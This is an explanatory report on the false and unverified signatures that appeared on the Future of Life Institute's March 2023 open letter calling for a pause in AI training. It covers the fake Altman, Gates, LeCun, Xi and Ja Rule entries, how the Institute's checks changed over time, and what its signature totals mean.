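# Fake and unverified signatures on the March 2023 AI pause letter

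## What the letter asked for and how its signatures were gathered

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. By the first evening the public list of signatories had more than a thousand names, but some were fake. At various times the list included OpenAI head Sam Altman, Bill Gates, Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, whose names had all been entered by other people.

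The letter's full title is *Pause Giant AI Experiments: An Open Letter*, but it is usually called the pause letter. It came out two weeks after OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, launched GPT-4. GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Microsoft had put $10 billion into OpenAI and was building OpenAI's models into its Bing search engine, and Google had hurried out a competitor called Bard. Six months later, in Semafor's *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and the Institute's president, recalled that AI had moved a lot faster that spring than many people expected.

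### The demand

The central request of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was that all AI labs immediately stop training anything "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause had to be public, verifiable by outsiders, and joined by every key developer. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, the Institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

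The request was narrower than much of the argument about it suggested. Companies could keep selling and improving their existing systems, and AI research in general could continue. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Systems that followed the protocols would have to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The Institute also wanted policymakers to set up AI regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, make developers liable for harm and pay for safety research.

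Most of the letter's reasons for a pause were phrased as questions. Should machines flood the public with propaganda? Should they take over all the jobs, even the satisfying ones? Should humanity build minds that might replace it? These worries are quite different, so someone who cared about only one of them could still have a reason to sign.

Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out that the letter did not define a model's "power" or explain how anyone would verify a pause. In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), dated 31 March, the Future of Life Institute proposed the total amount of computation in a training run as a rough measure of power, so that a pause could apply above some threshold, but it named no figure.

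The letter's first footnote cites a dozen books and papers to support the claim that AI poses profound risks. Researchers whose work is cited in the footnotes did not necessarily sign the letter or even know about it, though some, including Tegmark, did sign.

### Who wrote it

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter. The Institute says they consulted Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and the heads of several nonprofits that work on AI. The other signers learned of the letter when the Institute asked them to sign it, and they had no say in the text.

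Tegmark founded the Institute in 2014 with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and several others. It had collected signatures before the 2023 letter. Its website hosts the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, which more than 5,000 scientists have signed, by the Institute's count.

*AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* (Hendrix, 2023) described the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, as a Pennsylvania nonprofit that Elon Musk funded and advised. Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, gave the Institute $10 million in 2015, according to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*. The Musk Foundation gave about €3.5 million more in 2021, which made it the Institute's largest listed donor that year, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed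 campaign citing their research* first called the foundation the Institute's primary donor, which Reuters later corrected to "major". Musk had also co-founded OpenAI and then fallen out with it.

The Future of Life Institute's own people also signed the letter. A PDF edition of *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), made by the Institute on 5 May, lists a sample of the most prominent signers, and seven of them are Institute co-founders, officers or staff. The entries state these affiliations openly, but the overlap is relevant when someone describes the list as the independent verdict of a field.

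### Two routes to one list

Some people signed because the Institute wrote to them. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper for an MIT course that drew on replies from 37 early signers, reports that the Institute personally approached hundreds of leading researchers and industry figures, and got their signatures, in the weeks before release. That period was probably no more than two weeks for anyone who saw wording that named GPT-4, because OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March and the public saw the letter on the 28th. This route had a safeguard, because the Institute had chosen whom to ask and so had some idea who was answering.

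Everyone else used a web form. An invitation to sign appeared below the letter, and anyone could fill in the form under their own name or someone else's.

At first the Institute published names from the form on the public list before anyone had confirmed them. Users of LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about advanced AI, noticed this almost at once. In the thread *FLI open letter*, one commenter complained that the organisers "didn't even have a verification hold on submitted names". Another believed that the Institute had checked the famous names at the top one by one, and that someone there was deleting fakes as they turned up.

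Under a hold before publication, no name appears until someone or something has checked it. A third commenter had helped run an earlier petition this way, in support of the blogger Scott Alexander. One of two organisers read every name before it went up, and if a name looked doubtful, they conferred or made inquiries. They looked at the queue only every hour or two, so names went up in batches through the day. The same thread includes an estimate that checking emails would have delayed high-profile signers of the pause letter by 6 to 48 hours.

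That seems a small price, and smaller still given the first route. The Institute already had hundreds of signatures from people it had approached itself. It could have shown those from the first minute and made only the strangers wait. (It did later add checks, and the Future of Life Institute now describes email verification, spam filters and a staff review for every name it publishes.)

The form and the public list were separate, so this report uses different terms for their entries. A submitted signature is an entry sent through the form, whether or not the Institute displayed it. A displayed signature is one that appeared on the public list. A false signature is one entered by someone other than the person named. A real signature that the signer later withdrew is not false. For example, Ken Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University signed the letter and asked the Institute to remove his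 name a day later, according to Wired's story *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*.

On Friday 31 March, Reuters reported more than 1,800 signatures, while Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, reported that over 30,000 people had signed. The Institute had by then stopped showing new names but was still collecting them, so Reuters probably gave the number of signatures displayed and the newsletter the number submitted.

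### The embargo and the dates

The letter went to the press under embargo, meaning that journalists received it early and agreed not to publish anything until a set hour. An embargo gives reporters time to read and make calls, and it concentrates coverage on one day. This suited the pause letter because much of the story was who had signed, and reporters could check a famous person's signature by asking them. Gorrell recorded in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that Krystal Hu of Reuters confirmed that Musk and Emad Mostaque, the head of the image-generation company Stability AI, were real signers.

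Someone shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended, while its page was already accepting signatures, so people who had never agreed to the embargo could add any names they liked. The Future of Life Institute blamed this early sharing for its trouble with verification, and some false signatures do date from before the release. The leak explains how pranksters found the form so soon, but not why the form put their entries on the list, and Gorrell found Altman's name there again after the embargo had ended.

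The letter's wording was also still changing. *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* originally quoted a version in which the pause covered "the currently-being-trained GPT-5". OpenAI told Wired that it was not training GPT-5, and late on 29 March Wired added a note that an earlier draft of the letter had contained an error. Some early signatories may also have seen that version before the Institute changed it.

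All this has left the letter with three different publication dates. The page is dated 22 March 2023, and Struckman and Kupiec took that as the day of publication. Reuters more carefully called it a letter "dated" March 22. Nobody beyond the invited signers and journalists seems to have been discussing it that day.

The letter became public on the evening of Tuesday 28 March. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), a post on a news site for philosophers, reported over 1,100 names as of Tuesday night, and Vice also said the letter was published on Tuesday. Stein-Perlman (2023) linked to it on the Effective Altruism Forum in *FLI open letter*, a post time-stamped 04:04 on 29 March. If the forum uses Universal Time, that was just after 9 p.m. on Tuesday in California and just after midnight in New York.

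It was already Wednesday morning in London, and most people heard the news that day. Kahn's story went up at 6:34 a.m. Eastern time, and Bengio and Tegmark held a press conference later in the day. This is presumably why The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk and prominent computer scientists call for a halt* (2023) and Mathews's *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam* (2023) date the letter's release to Wednesday. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), from Bengio's own research institute, Mila, dates his signature to 29 March, but Daily Nous listed him among Tuesday night's signatories.

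### Why the names mattered

The pause letter contained no new research, and people had been warning about advanced AI for years. The news was that these particular people had signed a demand to stop. Kahn's headline began with Musk and Wozniak. The Philadelphia Inquirer story listed signers whom the Institute called confirmed, starting with Bengio, Russell and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Vice also found employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft on the list, but nobody from OpenAI.

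Struckman and Kupiec say the expert signatures gave the letter the credibility that made it famous. The signers they interviewed mostly valued their own signatures for their effect on people who read the list, and few expected an actual pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, called the letter "the only way to attract the attention that we have attracted" from regulators and the press. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would.

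The letter had some of the influence its signers had hoped for. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *FLI open letter* said the BBC led its six o'clock radio news with the letter. Another predicted that scientists, lobbyists, politicians and journalists would be able to point to it to justify their own work on AI risk. The Future of Life Institute soon reported that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, was using the letter to press member states on AI ethics, though the Institute had good reason to play up such influence.

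Readers have to trust a list of names like this more than they trust an argument, because they can judge an argument without knowing who made it, but the list is worthless to them unless the people on it really signed. A single false signature can also do disproportionate damage. A stranger's name among 1,100 changes nothing, but Altman's made it appear that the head of OpenAI was calling on his own company to stop.

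## The false names that appeared in the first days

Five false signatures are on record from the letter's first days: Sam Altman, Bill Gates, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, Xi Jinping and the rapper Ja Rule. The evidence for them is uneven. The Institute admitted that the Altman and Gates signatures were fake, and LeCun publicly denied signing, but the only evidence for Ja Rule's is one journalist's remark that the name "seems to have appeared". Nobody has publicly identified the people who submitted these names.

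### Tuesday night: Altman, Gates and LeCun

The first false signatures to appear were those of Altman and Gates. Gorrell, writing for the technology publication Pirate Wires, reported that both names were at the top of the list before the embargo ended. Gorrell asked the Institute about them by email that night. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and the Institute's vice-president, replied that both signatures "were fake", and that the Institute had removed them and tightened its vetting as soon as it became aware of them. His reply is strong evidence because it came from the people who ran the list and embarrassed them.

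Aguirre's email is nearly the only evidence that the letter had a fake Bill Gates signature. It seems sufficient, because it is hard to see why an organiser would falsely report a fake signature on its own letter.

More sources report Altman's false signature. Perrigo (2023), in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, reported for TIME that Altman's name had briefly appeared on the list and then vanished. TIME published the story at 12:01 a.m. in New York, so the Institute must have removed the name at least once before then. A Bloomberg story reprinted by Carrier Management (2023), an insurance trade magazine, also places the name on the list on Tuesday night. Within about a day, both OpenAI and the Institute had denied that Altman signed. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong gave the denial to Bloomberg, and a spokesperson for the Institute gave it to Narayan, Hu and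 colleagues at Reuters for *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing ‘risks to society’*. OpenAI had not replied to Reuters when the agency published its first story.

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning. Bengio's signature was real and was first on the list. With LeCun's name also on the list, it would have looked as if two of the three prizewinners wanted a pause, though LeCun and Bengio disagreed about it.

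LeCun denied signing the letter in a Twitter post and rejected its premise. The post's identification number, which encodes the time of posting, dates it to 10:55 p.m. on Tuesday in New York. Forum users soon noticed that his entry was gone, though the exact hour is unclear. His denial establishes that the signature was false, and his later conduct is consistent with it. In April, according to the Lifeboat Foundation (2023), LeCun and Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, argued against the proposed pause at an online event.

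### Why Altman's signature would have been news

The letter asked for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's own model. A company whose best model was weaker could keep training until it caught up, but OpenAI would have had to stop at once. If Altman had really signed, the company with the most to lose would have agreed to the pause, and its rivals would have found it much harder to refuse.

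The letter also quoted a recent OpenAI statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and followed this with "We agree. That point is now." Altman's name under the letter would have made it look as if OpenAI agreed that the time had come.

It would also have been surprising for Altman to sign the same letter as Musk, because the two were feuding. They had co-founded OpenAI, and Semafor reported that Musk told Altman in 2018 that the venture had fallen fatally behind Google. Musk left the board that year and later attacked the company for putting profit first. The Bloomberg story noted that Altman had called Musk a "jerk" on a podcast shortly before the letter came out.

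The early version of the letter that Wired quoted described GPT-5 as already in training. Readers who saw Altman's name below that wording could have taken the signature as confirmation that GPT-5 was on its way, which OpenAI denied.

The fake worked partly because it was conceivable that Altman would sign a letter asking for more caution. He had spoken openly about the dangers of AI. Fortune (2023) recalled his remark at a venture capital event earlier that year that the worst case was "lights-out for all of us".

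### Wednesday: Altman again, Xi Jinping and Ja Rule

Altman's name appeared on the list a second time after Tuesday night's removals, according to Gorrell, once the embargo was over and the letter was circulating widely on Twitter. By then Aguirre had told Gorrell about the tighter vetting.

The Verge's story of 29 March, *Elon Musk and top AI researchers call for pause*, also warned readers to be cautious about new names on the list, because people were reportedly adding some as a joke, including Altman's.

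The full Xi entry survives because a forum user copied it into a comment. It gave his affiliation as "Poeple's Republic of China" and his position as "Chairman of the CCP", and it listed three foreign decorations: Kazakhstan's Order of the Golden Eagle, Russia's Order of Saint Andrew and Belgium's Order of Leopold. Another user pointed out that Xi holds all three.

The main reason to disbelieve the Xi entry is that China's leader does not set AI policy by filling in an American nonprofit's web form. The job title is also wrong, since the Chinese Communist Party abolished the post of chairman in 1982 and Xi leads the party as its general secretary. Forum users joked that the misspelling cast doubt on the signature, but it is weaker evidence. The Future of Life Institute's list also had an "Assitant professor", a "Full Proessor" and a professor of "Philisiphy", and nobody has suggested that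 those people were impostors.

The copy of the Xi entry seems to have been posted in reply to the news of LeCun's denial, so the entry was probably still on display after 10:55 p.m. on Tuesday. It is unclear whether the entry went up before or after the embargo ended. Vice named Xi, Altman and LeCun among the people impersonated on the list. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, a South Korean summary of press coverage that included a Guardian report, named Xi and LeCun. Neither article quoted a denial from Beijing or a statement by the Institute naming Xi. The evidence is therefore a forum copy and press reports, which is enough in Xi's case but would be rather weak for an ordinary professor.

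Ja Rule's name is the least certain of the five. Gorrell reported, probably on Wednesday 29 March, that the rapper "seems to have appeared" at the top of the list that day. Gorrell did not cite a denial from Ja Rule or an admission from the Institute, and the other press accounts of the fakes do not mention him. The name may well have been there, since Gorrell had got the Institute to confirm the Altman and Gates fakes the night before, but this is one reporter's hedged observation of a page that kept changing.

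While Gorrell was writing, the Institute put up a notice that it had stopped adding names to the public list. A copy of the list made while the notice was up has none of the five names among its first two hundred. This is good evidence that the Institute had removed Altman, Gates and Ja Rule, who had all reportedly been at the top. It is weaker evidence for Xi and LeCun, whose entries may have been much further down, but Vice reported that the Institute had cleaned up the list before pausing it.

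There were probably other fakes. Perrigo wrote that TIME could not verify that every signature was genuine. Readers caught false entries for famous people such as Xi Jinping, but one for an unknown engineer would have been much harder to notice.

### What Altman and Gates said about the letter

Altman and Gates both gave their real opinions of the letter in April, and neither agreed with its central request.

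Gates spoke first, in an interview with Reuters on Monday 3 April. Rigby's *Bill Gates says calls to pause AI won't 'solve challenges'* describes these as his first public comments since the letter came out. He did not think that asking "one particular group" to pause would solve the problem. He questioned who could stop, whether every country would agree to, and why they should. He thought a pause would be complicated to enforce, and preferred to "identify the tricky areas" while using a technology with obvious benefits.

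Part of this is mistaken, because the letter asked every lab to pause, not just one group. The question about other countries is harder to answer, since the letter did not explain how anyone would get them all to take part.

Gates's view was unsurprising. His blog post "The Age of AI has begun", dated 21 March, one day before the letter's date, argued that AI should help reduce some of the world's worst inequities. He had also called AI as revolutionary as mobile phones or the internet, and he had co-founded Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer. Rigby did not report any comment from him on the false signature, so Aguirre's admission remains the proof that it was fake.

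Altman was warmer about the letter when he spoke by video at an MIT event on Thursday 13 April. Fox News' *Elon Musk to Tucker Carlson* quoted him as saying that he really agreed with "parts of the thrust". He thought that caution and more rigorous safety work were important, but that the letter was not "the optimal way to address it". Newsio's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses letter from Musk and other tech leaders* (2023) reported his complaint that it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause".

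According to Dixit (2023), in *'Lacked technical nuance'*, he also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, contrary to the earlier version of the letter. He pointed out that OpenAI had studied GPT-4's safety for more than six months between finishing its training and releasing it. Wong had made the same point in March, when she denied that he had signed.

This reply described a delay in releasing a model that OpenAI had already trained, whereas the letter demanded a six-month pause in training the next one. Altman seems to have sincerely supported delaying a release while refusing to stop training.

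Altman had not filled in the form, and the false signature also attributed to him a view he did not hold. He was closer to the letter's concerns than Gates or LeCun were, so someone who knew only that he worried about AI could easily have assumed he would sign.

### Whether the early leak explains the false names

In its FAQ of 31 March, the Future of Life Institute blamed the false names on the early leak, and wrote that people were "incorrectly and maliciously added" to the list before the Institute was ready to publish widely. The Institute said it had since improved its process and that all the names at the top were now genuine. The FAQ did not list the false names.

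Testing this account requires knowing when the embargo ended. TIME published its story at 12:01 a.m. New York time on Wednesday, and the first post in the Effective Altruism Forum thread followed, probably at 12:04. This timing suggests that the embargo ended at midnight.

The explanation fits the first fakes quite well. Gorrell placed Altman's first appearance, and Gates's only one, before the embargo ended. LeCun posted his denial about an hour before midnight, so someone must have entered his name earlier. Xi's entry could have come before or after midnight.

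But an early leak cannot explain Altman's second appearance or Ja Rule's. Both came after the letter's release, when the Institute had deliberately opened the page to everyone and had already promised tighter vetting.

Gorrell is the only source for both of these later appearances and could be mistaken. A browser can show an old copy of a page, which might explain why Altman's deleted name seemed to return, but not the appearance of Ja Rule, whom Gorrell had not reported on the list the night before. New false entries were also likely while a popular form was still publishing names without a proper check.

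A commenter in the *FLI open letter* thread on the Effective Altruism Forum offered a more generous version of the Institute's explanation, wondering whether the broken embargo had caught the Institute before it was ready. Perhaps it had planned to switch on its checks at the moment of release, and the leak opened the form to strangers a few hours too soon. Another commenter noted, at about 6 a.m. New York time on Wednesday, that the form now included an email check. The Institute may have had one ready or put one together overnight.

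If proper checks had been ready for midnight, the false names should have stopped around then. According to Gorrell, they did not. The checks were either late or too weak, and either way, the leak is not to blame for what happened on Wednesday.

The leak also does not explain why the form put entries straight onto the public list. Asia Business Daily reported the Guardian's explanation that the Institute had probably not verified the signers' identities well enough before the release. That accounts for all five names without requiring a leaker, whether they appeared before or after midnight.

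Because of the leak, journalists writing their first stories were looking at a list that already had fake names on it. The FAQ accurately said that some false names appeared before the Institute was ready, a problem that began with someone else's mistake, but it left out the ones that appeared afterwards.

Whether people added the names "maliciously" is harder to assess. The Verge reported that people were adding names as a joke, and Gorrell called the Ja Rule entry a troll. Gorrell compared it to a Dave Chappelle routine that mocks asking Ja Rule about the September 11 attacks. If that guess is right, the entry was aimed at the letter's reliance on famous people's opinions. That would not tell us much about whoever entered LeCun or Gates, since these may have been different people with different reasons.

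### Doubted names that were real

Several of the most surprising signatures were genuine, although the fake Altman and Gates signatures had given people reason to doubt others. People who worked in AI privately told Gorrell that they were "shocked" by some of the names.

Musk was a real signatory, as Krystal Hu of Reuters confirmed at the time, and he later talked about the letter as his own. In June, he said he had never expected anyone to go along with the pause (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*). The remark confirms that he signed, though it is a weak endorsement of the letter. If someone had used his name without permission, he would have said so, as LeCun did.

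Hu also confirmed the signature of Emad Mostaque, whose company, Stability AI, built the kind of technology the letter was meant to restrain. Mostaque told Bloomberg that he had signed, and urged people to put commercial priorities aside and "take a pause for the good of everyone". His own word and a second news agency's check leave no reasonable doubt that he signed.

Tegmark vouched to Gorrell for two others, Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Tegmark ran the organisation whose list was in question, so he was not a neutral witness. This hardly matters for Bengio, because his research institute, Mila, issued a statement saying he had signed the letter, and he defended it at a press conference on Wednesday.

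Harari's signature was very probably real, though the evidence for it is thinner and rests mostly on Tegmark's assurance. A false assurance would have been foolish, because LeCun had just shown how quickly a famous person could contradict the list. Harari's name was also still fifth from the top in the copy made after the Institute had stopped adding names.

Reporters confirmed other signatures incidentally, when they asked people why they had signed. Gary Marcus told Perrigo he felt a responsibility to speak out when companies would not take the risks seriously. Simeon Campos, who ran the safety start-up SaferAI, told him nobody could manage the risks of systems whose own inventors did not know how they worked. Bloomberg also reported that Tristan Harris, the executive director of the Center for Humane Technology, had signed. A spokesperson for the center told Bloomberg that all the high-profile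 signatories had been vetted by direct communication.

This kind of checking worked well only for signers whom reporters wanted to interview anyway. Reporters were not going to call the hundreds of others, and Aguirre told Bloomberg that the Institute did not have the capacity to verify all of them either.

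## How the Institute changed its checks, and what the signature total means

The Institute changed how it checked signatures several times in the letter's first three days, and it later adopted a more formal scheme. Each check stops some false signatures and lets others through. Suppose, for example, that a prankster picks a famous computer science professor who has not signed the letter, opens a free email account in the professor's name, and fills in the form with the professor's real job title and university.

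### Display first, delete later

On the night of Tuesday 28 March, this would have worked at once, and the prankster would not have needed the email account, because the form put new entries straight onto the public list. They stayed there until somebody noticed a problem.

Deleting fakes when people notice them works best for very famous names, because many readers know enough to be suspicious. By midnight, LeCun had publicly denied signing. The professor in the example would probably hear about the entry from a colleague within a day or so and complain, but a lecturer at a small college might never find out. The Institute could act only after the public had seen the fake.

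The Institute also missed some entries that should have been easy to catch. Hendrix noted on 29 March that it had removed the Altman and Gates signatures, but that the list still had an entry for "John Wick, The Continental, Massage therapist". John Wick is a film assassin and the Continental is a hotel for assassins, so no impersonated person would have written in to complain. Anyone at the Institute who read the entry would surely have deleted it, so probably nobody there had read it yet.

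### The email check

Aguirre did not explain how the Institute had tightened its vetting on Tuesday night. The first change outsiders described was the email check, which a commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's *FLI open letter* thread had noticed by early Wednesday morning.

A check of this kind usually sends a link to the address on the form and ignores the entry until someone clicks it. This stops people who invent an address. It also stops a prankster who enters the professor's real address, because the message goes to the professor, who then learns of the attempt. Adding hundreds of names becomes slower too, since every entry needs a working inbox. Some forms only test whether the address looks like an email address, which is much weaker, and the commenter did not say which kind of check this was.

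Email confirmation shows that the submitter controls the address. It does not stop a prankster who poses as a professor using a free email account, because the prankster controls that account and can click the confirmation link to get the false signature onto the list.

A stricter check would have accepted only work email addresses, as the Center for AI Safety did for its later statement. The prankster could not easily have gotten an address at the professor's university. But this check would also have excluded retired people, freelancers and everyone else without a work address, and the Institute had invited the general public to sign.

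### Holding names back

On Wednesday the Institute stopped adding names to the public list. In the notice that Gorrell copied, it said people could still sign, but it would not show new names until its vetting caught up. The notice gave "high demand" as the reason and did not mention false names.

If the Institute had collected 30,000 signatures by Friday, as its newsletter reported, people were signing at an average rate of about seven a minute, day and night. But demand alone would not have been a reason to stop showing names, and the Institute needed to catch up because it had been publishing names it had not vetted.

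A spokesperson for the Center for Humane Technology said more clearly, in a Bloomberg story reprinted by Carrier Management, that new signatures now needed human review before they appeared. The Center is a slightly odd source for this, since it is a separate organisation whose director had only signed the letter, but the description fits the Institute's notice.

The most important change was to hold each signature back from publication until someone approved it. Previously, an entry stayed on the list unless someone objected. An attentive reviewer would catch fake entries such as "John Wick" and "Xi Jinping".

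A fake signature using a real professor's name and a free email account might still pass review. It does no harm while it waits in the queue, but it looks plausible to a reviewer because the professor exists, has that job, and is the sort of person who might well sign. To catch the fake, the reviewer would have to suspect the free email account, or find the professor's address on the university's website and write to it. Neither the Institute nor the spokesperson explained what the reviewers did.

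### The names at the top

Direct verification would catch a prankster who signed as a professor, provided the Institute found the professor's contact details independently. If it wrote to the address on the form, the prankster could confirm the fake signature.

This kind of checking is slow, and the Institute reserved it for prominent signers. Its notice on Wednesday described the signatures "near the top of the list" as directly verified. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), dated that Friday, promised only that the names at the top were genuine.

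Vice reported a much broader claim from the Institute, that all signatories had been "independently verified through direct communication". The same article gave the number of signers as more than 30,000. The claim cannot be literally true. Contacting 30,000 people at one minute each would take 500 hours, and Aguirre had told Bloomberg that the Institute could not verify the whole list when it had little more than 1,100 names. The sentence in Vice comes just after a list of notable signers, so the Institute was probably talking about them.

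The Institute was sensible to check the prominent names first, since a fake signature in Sam Altman's name does far more damage than one in a lecturer's. But it did not say how far down the list those checks went. Readers therefore could not tell how much to trust the sixtieth name, though they could be fairly confident about the fifth and should not have been about the five-hundredth.

It is also unclear how names got to the top of the list, where the fake Altman and Gates signatures appeared on Tuesday night. If staff moved them there by hand, they did so without asking either man. If the page sorted names automatically, a high position did not show that anyone had checked the name. Either way, the assurance about the top of the list could not have been true before Wednesday, and Gorrell's report that Ja Rule seemed to be there that day casts some doubt on whether it was true even then.

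Whether the Institute caught a fake signature in a professor's name would depend on how famous the professor was. The Institute would probably ask someone as well known as Bengio whether the signature was real, but it might not ask a professor who was well known only among computer scientists.

Some people who worked in AI privately told Gorrell that the list was "basically impossible to vet" and that they "didn't trust any of it". They were too pessimistic about the top names, several of which reporters confirmed independently, but their doubts about the other thousand or so were reasonable.

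### What an earlier hold would have cost

The Institute could have held names back from the start, as the organisers of the Scott Alexander petition did. The main drawback would have been delay, estimated on LessWrong at up to two days for high-profile signers.

The pause letter's signatures were also much more work to check than that petition's. At seven signatures a minute, more than 400 would arrive every hour. If reading each entry took ten seconds, an hour of signatures would take about 70 minutes to read. Two people splitting the work could just about keep up, but they would fall behind when one of them slept or a doubtful name needed investigating. Holding signatures until they were checked would have required more staff or created a long queue.

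The Institute still ended up with a long queue. The list had just over 1,100 names when Gorrell saw the notice on Wednesday, and Reuters reported more than 1,800 signatures on Friday. If Reuters was counting displayed signatures, the Institute was still releasing about 350 names a day during the pause, while thousands more arrived. At that rate, clearing the backlog would have taken more than eleven weeks, though the Institute presumably got faster.

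A hold would also have made the first signature count smaller. Kahn's headline on Wednesday morning put it at over 1,100. With a hold, the Institute might have launched with only the several hundred people it had approached itself. The letter would still have been a big story, because the headlines were about Musk and Wozniak.

Holding a real name back for too long mildly annoys one person, but displaying a false name forces the person named to deny it in public, and the press coverage remains after the entry is gone. Because the letter depended so heavily on its signers' reputations, a day's delay was a much less harmful mistake.

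### The later scheme

The Future of Life Institute has since published an explanation of its two levels of signature verification. For every signature it publishes, the Institute verifies the email address, filters for spam and duplicates, and has a member of its "data vetting team" review the entry. It also labels some signatures "verified", which means it has either been in direct contact with the signer or found a public online declaration by the signer.

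Someone posing as the professor passes the email check as easily as before. A spam filter is designed to catch junk and automated entries, so it is unlikely to stop a single careful entry by a person. The duplicate filter matters only if the professor has also signed, and if the fake came first, it could remove the real signature and keep the fake. The staff review stops the fake if the reviewer notices the odd email address and asks the professor, but a reviewer who only reads the entry will publish the name without a label.

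Getting the label would be much harder. The prankster would have to intercept the Institute's attempt to contact the professor, or fake a public statement. Someone could try to fake a statement with a lookalike social media account, but the professor's university page would be very difficult to fake.

The label's main advantage over the 2023 assurances is that it applies to individual names, so readers no longer have to guess where the top of the list ends. A name without a label has still passed some checks, but the Institute does not claim to have heard from that person.

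It is less clear which letters the scheme covers, and since when. The same explanation accompanies the signatory lists for two other Future of Life Institute letters, the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016) and the letter on research priorities in AI. The earliest known copy is of the autonomous weapons list and dates from December 2025. The pause letter's main page did not include the explanation in August 2026.

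The wording is identical from letter to letter and refers to "all published signatures", so it is probably the Institute's general policy and probably covers the pause letter too. But the explanation is not evidence of what the Institute did in March 2023. Some people signed the pause letter before anyone had noticed an email check on the form, so the policy would be true of their signatures only if the Institute checked them afterwards. Perhaps it did, but it has not said so.

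The pause letter's page now has a corrections section, where the Future of Life Institute gives an email address for anyone who believes that their signature "has been added in error" or has other concerns about it. People who change their minds can use it, as can victims of impersonation once they discover that their names are on the list. The Institute has to be careful with these requests, because a prankster could ask it to remove a real signature.

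### What the total counts

All these checks affect the signature total, and what it means depends on where in the process someone counts. A fake professor's signature waiting in the queue has been submitted but not displayed. If the Institute announces the number of submissions, that number includes the fake, even though no reader can see it.

Something like this seems to have happened in the first week. In its FAQ of 31 March, the Future of Life Institute wrote that more than 1,800 CEOs and more than 1,500 professors had signed. That makes at least 3,300 people, far more than the total of just over 1,800 that Reuters gave on the same day. So the Institute was apparently counting CEOs and professors whose names it had not yet displayed, and who were CEOs and professors because they had typed it into a form. (The Institute called the FAQ a live document, so it may also have updated the numbers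 later.)

The displayed list grew from over 1,100 names on Wednesday morning to about 1,400, and then to the 1,800 Reuters reported on Friday. Akhil's newsletter gave a figure of over 30,000 the same day. The difference of about 28,000 between the two Friday figures does not represent new supporters.

The later totals are harder to interpret. Within months of the letter, Struckman and Kupiec wrote that over 50,000 people had signed. But the Future of Life Institute's September 2023 press release, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI*, gave the number as "more than 30,000", and Aguirre repeated that figure in *The Pause Letter* (2024) on the first anniversary.

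An organisation that wants attention for its letter would be unlikely to describe 50,000 supporters as "more than 30,000", even though the phrase is literally true. Perhaps 50,000 people had submitted signatures and the Institute had accepted a little over 30,000 of them. That would reconcile the figures, and would also mean that "more than 30,000" referred to submissions in March and to accepted signatures in September. The Institute has not confirmed any of this.

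The press release also described the 30,000 as "experts, researchers, industry figures and other leaders". This is an overstatement, because anybody could sign. By the Institute's figures from March, CEOs and professors made up only about 11 percent of the signers, though many of the others were surely researchers or engineers. Aguirre's anniversary article more accurately called them "individuals", including some eminent experts.

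The exact totals from 2026 do not match either. A copy of the letter's page fetched in February 2026 has 33,705 signatures, while the copy stored in August has 31,810, a drop of 1,895, or nearly 6 percent. The lower number also appears in a copy of the Future of Life Institute's index page, *FLI Open Letters*, stored in May, which lists slightly more signatures, 34,378, for the autonomous weapons letter.

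The total may have fallen long before 2026. The copies are dated February and May 2026, but those dates don't reliably show how old their contents are. The index is supposed to list all the Institute's open letters, yet it omits the *Statement on Superintelligence* from September 2025, so its contents may be much older than May 2026. If they are, the February copy was probably out of date too, since otherwise the total would have had to rise by 1,895 and then return to exactly the same number.

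The cause of the difference is also unknown, and the Institute does not seem to have explained it. The Institute could have deleted fakes or duplicates, removed names at signers' request, or changed what it counts. Nearly two thousand fakes would be far more embarrassing than the same number of duplicates, but the difference alone is not evidence that the Institute purged false signatures.

The Institute does not define the current figure either. Its page shows 31,810 under the heading "Signatures", with a link to the full list of signatories further down, which suggests that the number refers to displayed signatures. The page does not show how many of them have been verified by direct contact or a public declaration.

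## Real signers who disagreed with the letter, and researchers who objected to being cited

Quite a few of the pause letter's real signers disagreed with large parts of it, so even a verified signature doesn't show that the person agreed with the text.

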